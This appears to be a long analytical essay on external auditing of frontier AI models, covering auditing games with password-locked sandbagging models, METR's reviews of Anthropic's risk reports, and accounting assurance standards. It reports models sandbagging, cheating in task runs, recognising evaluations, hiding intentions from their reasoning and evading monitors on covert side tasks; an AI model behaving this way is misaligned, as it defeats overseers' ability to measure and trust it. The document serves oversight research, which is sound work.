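If the reviewer chose those 50 records at random, the chance of missing all five bad ones would be less than 3%. A reviewer who sees 50 clean records chosen this way can therefore be fairly confident that the other 50 don't include five bad ones.

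If the developer chose the 50 records instead, it could leave out all five bad ones, and the reviewer would see a clean set whether or not there was any sabotage. The reviewer would learn only that the developer has at least 50 clean records. They could conclude far less than in the first case, despite reading the same number of pages with the same care.

A developer can mislead reviewers without intending to. Suppose it withholds every record about a new training method to keep the method from competitors, and the method also happens to cause the sabotage. The reviewers then don't see the records they need. Even when a developer acts in good faith, a reviewer should ask whether its reason for withholding evidence is connected to the danger.

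METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but because evidence about what speeds up AI research is naturally useful to competitors, public readers are missing evidence on the main question the report assessed.

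METR's staff had seen the redacted evidence, so this gap was a problem only for readers. METR also said much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Even readers who trust METR completely can't tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way, and they shouldn't treat the unredacted evidence as a fair sample of the whole.

Reviewers can reduce the harm when a developer chooses which evidence to leave out. They can ask for a complete list of the records and pick some at random to inspect. If they keep access to the same version of the model, they can repeat tests themselves, which Charnock and colleagues say stops developers from showing only their best runs. They can also question the developer directly. For GPT-5, METR listed the assumptions it relied on in an assurance checklist and asked OpenAI to confirm or deny them. METR said the answers made it more confident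 that its results were not misleading.

Direct questions, such as those on a checklist, make it riskier for a developer to hide something, because a false answer is a lie, while a missing record may look like an oversight. They work less well when the developer has a respectable reason not to answer, and they can't reveal a problem the developer doesn't know about.

### Experiments with planted problems

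Researchers can get a rough idea of what reviewers miss by building models with known problems and asking other people to find them. They call this an auditing game. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early one in 2025, using a model with a hidden objective. It inspired the UK AISI experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during a test. The newer game added harmless models designed to attract false accusations.

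A red team of three or four people produced five models for the main game. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but some had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was. It also had to give evidence that a referee could follow.

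In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts, compare the models with a weaker one known to be harmless, and use probes, which are simple detectors of signs of deception in the activations. It could not train the models. The team identified one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. This training exposed the sandbagging model the team had missed earlier. But the team classified only two of the five models correctly over the whole phase, which was still worse than guessing.

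| Phase | Main forms of access | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcripts, prompting, activation probes | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | Training on up to 16 correct examples | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

The false alarms are as worrying as the miss. In the first phase, this team flagged all of the harmless models, a false-alarm rate of 100%, compared with 5% in the illustrative test. It flagged only half of the sandbaggers, so a flag was, if anything, slight evidence that a model was harmless. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* does not estimate detection rates because the experiment was so small. But a developer would soon stop listening to a reviewer who flagged harmless models this often.

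The black-box methods failed largely because the red team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their deliberate errors looked like a weaker model's real mistakes. Probes did better than reading transcripts, but the double negatives caused errors, and the blue team found the probe results hard to interpret and trust.

Training was the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct example made every sandbagging model perform fully on that kind of question, though examples from other kinds of test did not work. Some harmless models also improved after training, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This suggests that a reviewer who mainly wants to know what a model can do could train it before measuring it, without establishing whether it had been sandbagging.

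The game may have been too hard in some ways and too easy in others. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, much as a dishonest developer might. A model that sandbagged on its own, without such training, might leave traces in its reasoning that these models did not. But a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that resists because of its own goals. Both sandbagging models also shared a base model, Llama 3.3 70B, which is much weaker than current frontier models.

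*AuditBench* (2026) suggests that more access does not always produce better audits. In its tests, AI agents investigated 56 models with hidden behaviours, using whichever tools the researchers gave them. The agents did best with "scaffolded" black-box tools, which use a second model to generate a wide variety of inputs. They were less successful with tools for inspecting or changing the audited model's internals.

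An investigator may make better use of a familiar tool than of a powerful one whose output is hard to read, which would fit the blue team's trouble with its probes. *AuditBench* is therefore evidence against assuming that access to internals will help by itself. It is less reassuring about a model that someone has trained to look harmless, because the benchmark's planted behaviours differ from the sandbagging in the UK game, where the red team tried to defeat black-box methods. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, an agent's success rate also doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model.

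### Upper limits on what a model can do

For several years, developers could often argue that a model was safe because it was not capable enough to be dangerous. Limited testing supports this argument quite well if the model is clearly weak. With better elicitation, the agents that ARC tested in 2023 might have completed a few more tasks, but they were a long way from completing the hardest ones. Reviewers now find it much harder to show that a model falls so far short.

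METR's best-known measure of ability, the time horizon, is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR with few tasks that could set an upper limit on its time horizon.

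METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, or less than one working day to more than eight. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee, gives two more reasons the estimate is uncertain. METR's task collection had relatively few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long a person would take on them instead of measuring it. A reviewer could not have determined from this evidence whether the model could carry out a week-long cyberattack.

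UK AISI ran into the same difficulty with its simulated company network. According to Engadget, the institute spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to get through. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. UK AISI said the results showed the models' minimum capabilities and that their actual capabilities were probably higher. The test can still show that a model is dangerous, but it can no longer show how dangerous.

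In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models' abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the results. METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original collection, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement than at coding.

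Models did badly on two of the new tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These failures matter for risk because a system that is bad at choosing what to investigate would have trouble running a research programme alone.

Failures at designing useful evaluations set a less secure upper limit on a model's ability than coding failures used to. People have to judge whether an evaluation is useful, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement, and a reviewer with four days could not repeat the test on many models. A model that failed might also produce a useful design if it had better instructions. The update gives reviewers a place to look for weaknesses, but a developer would need much more evidence to argue that a model couldn't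 automate research.

Longer tasks also do not settle whether the measure reflects real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that it greatly exaggerates what models can do. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research to estimate the length of tasks that models complete successfully 80% of the time. His estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's measure and a general index of AI ability are 33 and 41 times longer.

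Part of this difference comes from how people measure task length. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but points out that it does not explain the whole gap. His argument is a good reason not to treat a test score as a minimum for every kind of work, since a model that can do a neat, self-contained task of several hours may fail at a much shorter one in the middle of a messy project.

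However, 80% reliability may be the wrong standard for safety, because a model can be unreliable enough to disappoint its users and still be dangerous. An employee who has to check and redo one piece of work in five may find the tool annoying. But an attacker who succeeds only 20% of the time has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts, provided that failures set the attacker back little and nobody notices them.

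### Claims that limited access can support

Black-box access is suited to testing what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, because the reviewer uses the model in the same way a customer does. If a skilled team spends two weeks trying to get past the filters and fails, it is reasonable to think that a novice with one evening will usually fail too. The team's failure does not justify the same conclusion about thousands of people who share their discoveries for months, or about someone who steals the weights and removes the filters.

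Comparisons can also be fairly reliable. When a new model and an older one take the same tests, with the same tools and effort, some of the tests' weaknesses affect both models and partly cancel out. If the new model does no better, showing that it is no more capable than the older one takes less evidence than showing that it is incapable. This reasoning fails if the new model is better at recognising tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra seems to be. A lower rate of bad behaviour could then mean that the model has improved, or that it has become better at noticing when it is being tested.

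A reviewer can reject a claim with much less evidence than it takes to confirm one, so partial evidence is well suited to finding flaws. One successful attack refutes the claim that a safeguard always works, and a reviewer who has never used the model can show that a developer's argument fails by finding a missing step. But if a reviewer with half the documents finds nothing wrong with an argument, the argument may still be unsound.

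Developers would most like to claim that a model has no hidden aims, that it can't do some dangerous thing under any conditions, or that it will practically never fail. These are also the hardest claims to support, and a few days of black-box tests cannot establish any of them. White-box access and information about training would help, but the auditing games show that capable people can get most of their answers wrong even with time and access to internals.

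Narrower claims of absence are possible. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs do not cheat on their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. This claim covers only current systems and one kind of motive, so researchers can check each new case of cheating for counterexamples, though they would have to repeat this for each new generation of models. A reviewer with limited access can make the same sort of claim by stating the conditions, for example that a particular team, using a particular version and set of tools, did not get the model to do a particular thing in 300 attempts. A developer that shortens this to "external experts found the model safe" claims much more than the evidence supports.

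## How a written opinion is produced

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented opinions of this kind, because METR usually publishes an account of how it worked alongside its conclusions. The first review, published on 28 October 2025, covered the pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In 2026 METR reviewed the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6 and twice reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI automating research. METR accepted each time that the risk was low, but its reasons changed considerably between reviews, and by May 2026 they came largely from outside Anthropic's report.

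### Ten weeks on the pilot report

A few METR employees had commented informally on early drafts before the official review began on 20 August 2025. On that day, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft that included the passages it planned to withhold from the public. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, but at first could not share its contents with most of METR. Anthropic soon also shared a draft of the review by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and let METR ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4. Other private material included sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and the evidence behind its earlier ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds.

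METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. Anthropic had to briefly explain its answer on each of ten main assumptions. Several were about training, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Others were that METR was seeing the raw text of the model's reasoning and not a summary, and that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating there. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had seen any version of the model, including early checkpoints, underperform on purpose.

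The broadest assumption was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

METR tried to check those answers in two ways. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew of an error could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not read them, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its Slack, and METR could contact these volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is a very weak check on a list of answers that ranges from training methods to the quality of METR's own access.

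After reading the draft and the checklist answers, METR asked for more detail on five topics. Anthropic answered some questions in writing and others on calls. Both documents went through several revisions, and the published review covers the version of the report that METR received on 26 October, two days before publication.

### What the questions uncovered

One of the five topics was how much pressure training had put on the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down without losing the intentions. That would falsely reassure anyone who later reads its reasoning. In its checklist answers, Anthropic indicated that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the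 report as a result.

The mistake probably happened because nobody had looked closely enough before answering. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic tried to mislead anyone. METR's request for evidence revealed a problem that the checklist alone had missed. METR followed up on only a few topics, so some of the other answers could contain similar mistakes.

The correction mattered to Anthropic's argument that if Opus 4 were hiding bad motives, it would have had to work out how to do so without writing anything down, which seemed very unlikely for a model of its ability. METR replied that the model might not need to work this out, because training could have made it a habit to leave such thoughts unwritten, especially if there had been some pressure to do so.

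Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much "effective compute" had grown between models. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of methods, so it counts improvements in algorithms as well as increases in computing power. Anthropic used the estimates to help argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7. It explained some of its method and later added evidence on whether Opus 4's final score on a programming benchmark fitted the trend from early in training. METR still could not directly verify the estimates, although it described this information as especially important to its view of what Opus 4 could do.

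METR also asked whether any employee had reported concerns about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of sabotage-related violations of its safety policy, and METR had only the company's word for this. METR received some evidence about the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, the automated systems that watch for bad behaviour, and considered testing them on its own collection of transcripts of misbehaviour. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the transcripts did not closely match the behaviours that the monitors looked for. That decision seems sensible, but it meant that METR examined Anthropic's reasoning far more independently than it examined the underlying facts.

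### How METR graded the argument

METR assessed each major claim on three scales:

- **Adequacy of information** is about whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly, or left ambiguities that a little more information would resolve.
- **Analytical rigour** is about whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic was realistic about the strength of its evidence.
- **Agreement** is about whether METR itself believes the claim.

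It also graded each objection by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about some claim but leaves the main conclusion unchanged. A critical issue is likely to affect the main conclusion. In the pilot review, a claim with at least one significant issue was graded "non-critical".

| Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4 | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
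|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Its deployment adds very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |

METR agreed more fully with the conclusion in the bottom row than with two of the claims meant to support it, because it also considered its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. A model that often fails at long tasks would struggle to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals. But this reassurance comes mostly from the model's weakness, so it will not apply to a stronger model.

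Besides the objection about unwritten motives, METR raised two other significant issues. It thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out the model recognising its alignment tests and behaving better in them. It also said Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the actions required for some routes to sabotage, mainly sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data. METR pointed out that current systems might be capable of these actions if a company took no precautions.

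The minor issues were often about evidence that didn't bear on the claim it was supposed to support. For example, Anthropic cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions as a sign of limited competence. METR thought this was barely any evidence about whether the model could complete a complex task. METR also thought that Opus 4 might reliably manage hour-long programming tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, but it did not think this would make the model a sabotage risk.

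An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were removed. METR said Anthropic had addressed some of these by revising the report and others by talking or writing to METR. Readers of the final list can't tell how many objections led to a better report and how many METR withdrew after a private explanation.

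Another limitation of the severity grades is that the absence of critical issues adds no information once readers know that the reviewer agrees with the main conclusion. A critical issue is one that threatens that conclusion, so a reviewer who accepts the conclusion for any reason will have none.

### The Opus 4.6 review

The next review was much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR began its official review six days later. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic sent back a revised risk report on 3 March, and METR submitted its updated review the next day.

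METR (2026) published its reviews of both the February and the March versions, with the differences between them. After Anthropic's revisions, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones, along with one it had already downgraded. One significant issue was that Anthropic's central argument treated reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, as the main way a model could acquire dangerous goals. METR thought such goals could also come from earlier stages of training. Readers can see which criticisms changed the report, which they could not do for the pilot.

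METR also marked some objections as resolved by private correspondence. In one case Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained privately, and METR dropped the objection. Readers don't learn what the explanation was.

Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments behind this finding had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

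The main disagreement was about evaluation awareness. Anthropic's alignment assessment combined simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals, monitoring of early use and outside testing, and it found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. METR agreed that the assessment had found no such evidence. But Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, and METR graded that claim "uncertain".

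In its defence, Anthropic said that it generated many new scenarios for each run and could adapt them when the model did something surprising. METR still expected that models could recognise these scenarios as artificial, and it wanted Anthropic to measure how often this happened and how it affected behaviour. METR also had its own evidence that the assessment could miss misbehaviour. While measuring the time horizons of the two models, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though its set-ups and methods of detecting cheating differed. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR did not take this as a strong sign of a hidden plan, but it worried that a process that missed some low-severity misbehaviour might have missed something worse.

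METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software.

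Three employees had originally answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards counted all of them as negative. In March, METR classed this as a minor issue. It thought the follow-up might have pressured people to change their answers, but it did not know enough about how Anthropic had conducted it to judge how much.

The survey was central to a different part of Anthropic's case, which METR examined in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. This part concerns the danger that a model could automate scientific research and so cause a catastrophe. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company based its judgement primarily on the survey of 16 employees.

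This time METR saw the survey questions. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, which would be alarming, Anthropic would still have reported the same result, 0 of 16. METR suggested adding a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1%, or letting people write down a percentage.

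The survey's wording also leaned towards reassurance. It told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Only employees whose answers implied more risk got follow-up questions. METR read summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had also made it sceptical that people can judge such things accurately, even under good conditions.

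METR learned through correspondence that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR still considered "0 of 16" inaccurate. A correct summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

The correction was small and didn't reverse METR's view of the risk. But the survey was Anthropic's main evidence, and an outsider reading only the published total could not have found the mistake. The original review counted it as a significant issue. METR also wrote an updated version of the review without the issue, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but advised readers to use the original, which assessed the report as METR had received it.

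### The right conclusion on the wrong evidence

Anthropic's argument also had a weakness that even a perfect survey would not have fixed. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low for the time being because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR pointed out that research could speed up enormously before it was fully automated. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while people decided only what to study, progress might still become dangerously fast. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator of automation in other sciences. It thought AI research probably was such an indicator, but lacked the expertise to check this for fields such as biology.

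In May, METR did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. If METR had had to rely on the report alone, it would likely have disagreed with that conclusion. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and because after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 substantially automating any science that could pose such a risk.

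A reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion and still find the developer's case for it insufficient. Anthropic, for example, privately gave METR additional information, including an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR said that this evidence meaningfully lowered its estimate of the risk, but it still needed evidence from outside the company to conclude that the risk was very low.

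### Low risk and an early warning

By November 2026 the disagreement had moved from the evidence to one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* included an updated threshold for automated AI research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI) describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Such a threshold can cover the danger that METR had said in May was missing, since research can double in speed while people are still directing it.

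Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached the early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models covered by the report, those of 15 July, had been low. However, METR thought it plausible that these models had crossed the threshold by that date. The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger becomes serious, while the developer still has time to strengthen its security and monitoring.

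The dispute was partly about a very small difference. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was therefore literally true, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to two. METR's separate study of the pace of research at Anthropic in October put the speed-up at about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to determine whether the speed-up was just below or just above a threshold of two, so "plausibly crossed" describes the situation better than a yes or a no.

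Not everyone at METR was so cautious. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who had read her METR colleagues' study and thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company analysis of where Anthropic stood against its safety policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold. That statement is based on the current pace of progress and on what Anthropic expects from its next models, so it doesn't settle whether the July models had crossed it.

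METR had much more access for its November opinion than it had in the spring. It read a private version of the risk report and used extensive internal data, and Rodriguez says the investigation lasted 11 weeks and included interviews with the people who build the models. Two weeks earlier, METR had published another opinion on the same Anthropic report after a much lighter process. In that opinion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. A reader told only that "METR reviewed the August report" can't tell which of these two kinds of scrutiny a given claim received.

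### What "agree" means

METR's agreement scale allows for support "by evidence in this report or from other sources", so "agree" in these reviews means that METR believes the claim, not that Anthropic has proved it. METR uses two other scales, for rigour and information, to record how good Anthropic's case is, but a headline that METR agrees with Anthropic leaves those ratings out.

Which of the two matters more depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader deciding whether to worry about Opus 4.6 needs METR's best overall judgement, which should take in relevant evidence even if Anthropic hadn't cited it. To decide whether to trust Anthropic's way of assessing its next model, a reader needs to know whether the company's own argument worked. In May METR concluded that the argument hadn't worked, even though it put "agree" in the row for the main conclusion.

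Outside evidence also affects how serious a flaw appears. METR said that without such evidence it would likely have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have classed some of its objections as critical if the answers had not been good enough. Anthropic's argument was equally weak either way, but METR graded the objections lower partly because the model had been on the market for months and nothing terrible had happened.

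That kind of evidence is only available after a release. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were already public when METR began to review the reports about them, so neither review could have informed the decision to release the model. METR was reassured that customers had used the models without incident, but those customers had also been exposed to any risk there was.

Like any other clean result, uneventful public use is better evidence against some dangers than others. If a model conceals a tendency towards sabotage, public use might rarely expose it, so a few weeks without incident are very weak evidence that the model lacks the tendency.

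Public use reveals more about what a model can do than about whether it has hidden goals, because many customers would be happy to show off a spectacular result. METR's use of this record in May was therefore better justified than it would have been for ruling out hidden goals, since the main issue was whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. But the companies most likely to automate AI research are AI developers, and they may not announce it.

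An absence of incidents also means little unless somebody is looking for them. In the pilot review, METR advised Anthropic to work harder to find and document incidents and to share them with reviewers, so that claims to have found none would be more convincing. For Opus 4.6, METR recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% to nearly full coverage.

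Both sabotage reports claimed that their conclusions would also hold for sufficiently similar models. METR agreed for the pilot and mostly agreed for Opus 4.6, but it was wary of relying too heavily on similarity. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was enough like Opus 4.5 to make dangerous goals very unlikely. METR replied that the changes in scale and training were plausibly too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance. METR also stated that its May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6 that Anthropic already had when the review was published.

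## How much assurance an opinion claims to give

A claim that METR marks "agree" looks the same whether METR investigated it for weeks or reviewed it lightly, so readers have to infer how thorough the review was from METR's description of its methods. Accountants face the same problem and solve it by wording their opinions to reflect how much evidence they gathered.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

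Accountants check many things besides company accounts, such as a sustainability report or a company's statement that it has obeyed a particular law. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers this work. It defines two levels of assurance by how much risk remains that the accountant has missed a material error, meaning one big enough to affect readers' decisions.

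For **reasonable assurance**, the accountant reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and makes a positive statement, such as "In our opinion, the company has complied with the law." Reasonable assurance is still less than certainty, because accountants check samples and use their judgement.

For **limited assurance**, the accountant does less work and accepts a higher risk. They might examine fewer items or rely more on asking staff questions. They then give a negative conclusion, that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the company has broken the law.

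The IAASB calls the chance that the checks miss an existing error "detection risk". It equals one minus a test's sensitivity, which neither AI reviewers nor accountants usually know. The IAASB accepts that ordinarily nobody can quantify the level of assurance, and that limited assurance can range from slightly more than a trivial amount to just short of reasonable assurance.

Because "limited assurance" covers a wide range, an accountant who gives it has to describe the work, normally in more detail than for reasonable assurance. They must also state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, and they may list some of the usual checks they left out. When a system card states only that outsiders "tested" a model, readers don't learn what the testers did, what they left out, or how much assurance the testing gives.

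Accountants also have to ask the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. METR's assurance checklist does a similar job. The IAASB treats these confirmations as necessary but never sufficient, and they can't replace other evidence that the accountant could reasonably expect to get. Anthropic's checklist answer about pressure on the chain of thought shows why, because Anthropic had to revise it when METR asked for details.

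### Qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers

An auditor who is satisfied with a company's accounts gives a clean opinion. *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* (2015), another IAASB standard, sets out three alternatives. The auditor can accept the accounts except for an identified problem (a qualified opinion), reject them as a whole (an adverse opinion), or decline to give an opinion (a disclaimer of opinion).

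The choice depends on whether the auditor found errors or lacked evidence, and on whether the effects are "pervasive". Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, could involve a substantial part of the accounts, or are fundamental to understanding the accounts.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
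| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor without enough evidence therefore has to judge how much damage an undetected error could do. ISA 705 includes two examples in which somebody refuses the auditor access to a business that the company partly owns. In the first, the business is one foreign investment among the company's assets, and the auditor gives a qualified opinion. In the second, it makes up over 90% of the company's net assets, and the auditor disclaims an opinion.

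When managers block auditors' work, the auditors must first ask them to remove the restriction. If the managers refuse, the auditors normally tell the board and look for the evidence elsewhere. If they still can't get enough evidence, and the possible effects are pervasive, they withdraw where the law allows it and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

The wording must make the gap in the evidence obvious. When an opinion is qualified because evidence is missing, it uses the phrase "except for the possible effects of". Auditors may not write "subject to", which the IAASB considers too weak. In a disclaimer, they write that they "were engaged to audit" the accounts, not that they audited them. They also can't add a clean opinion on one part of the same accounts, because it would contradict the disclaimer. The standard is still in use, and Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, issued a revised national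 version, *ISA (Ireland) 705*, in May 2026.

These rules might have changed METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, although it considered them especially important. An auditor in that position would have asked whether other evidence was sufficient. If it wasn't, the auditor could have agreed with Anthropic "except for the possible effects" of errors in those estimates, which would have put the limitation in the conclusion itself. Apollo Research came close to a disclaimer when it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too little time.

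### Four levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea of assurance to AI developers and proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These combine the scope of an audit, the auditor's access, the time the audit takes and how well it would stand up to a dishonest company. The access levels AL1 to AL3 cover less than this, mainly what a reviewer can see and for how long. A high AAL means readers can be more confident in the finding, even if the finding is that the company's safety practices are very poor.

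| Level | Scope | Typical access | Duration | Deception it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system and the decisions about it | Black-box access to several versions, with the chain of thought and control over filters; some private documents; interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | None; the auditor largely takes the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices | Grey-box access; full safety cases; samples of training logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across departments | Months at least | Cherry-picked test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
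| AAL-3, high | The whole company | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs, but not tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, including its hardware | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Continuous | Well-funded, determined cheating, unless the method is completely new |

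The scope widens because of what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. An auditor might find that a developer's main product is well controlled but miss an internal model with far broader permissions. Or the public service might have excellent security while the model weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

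A finding can also go out of date when the developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. An AAL-1 conclusion therefore stays valid only for a short time. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one customers are using.

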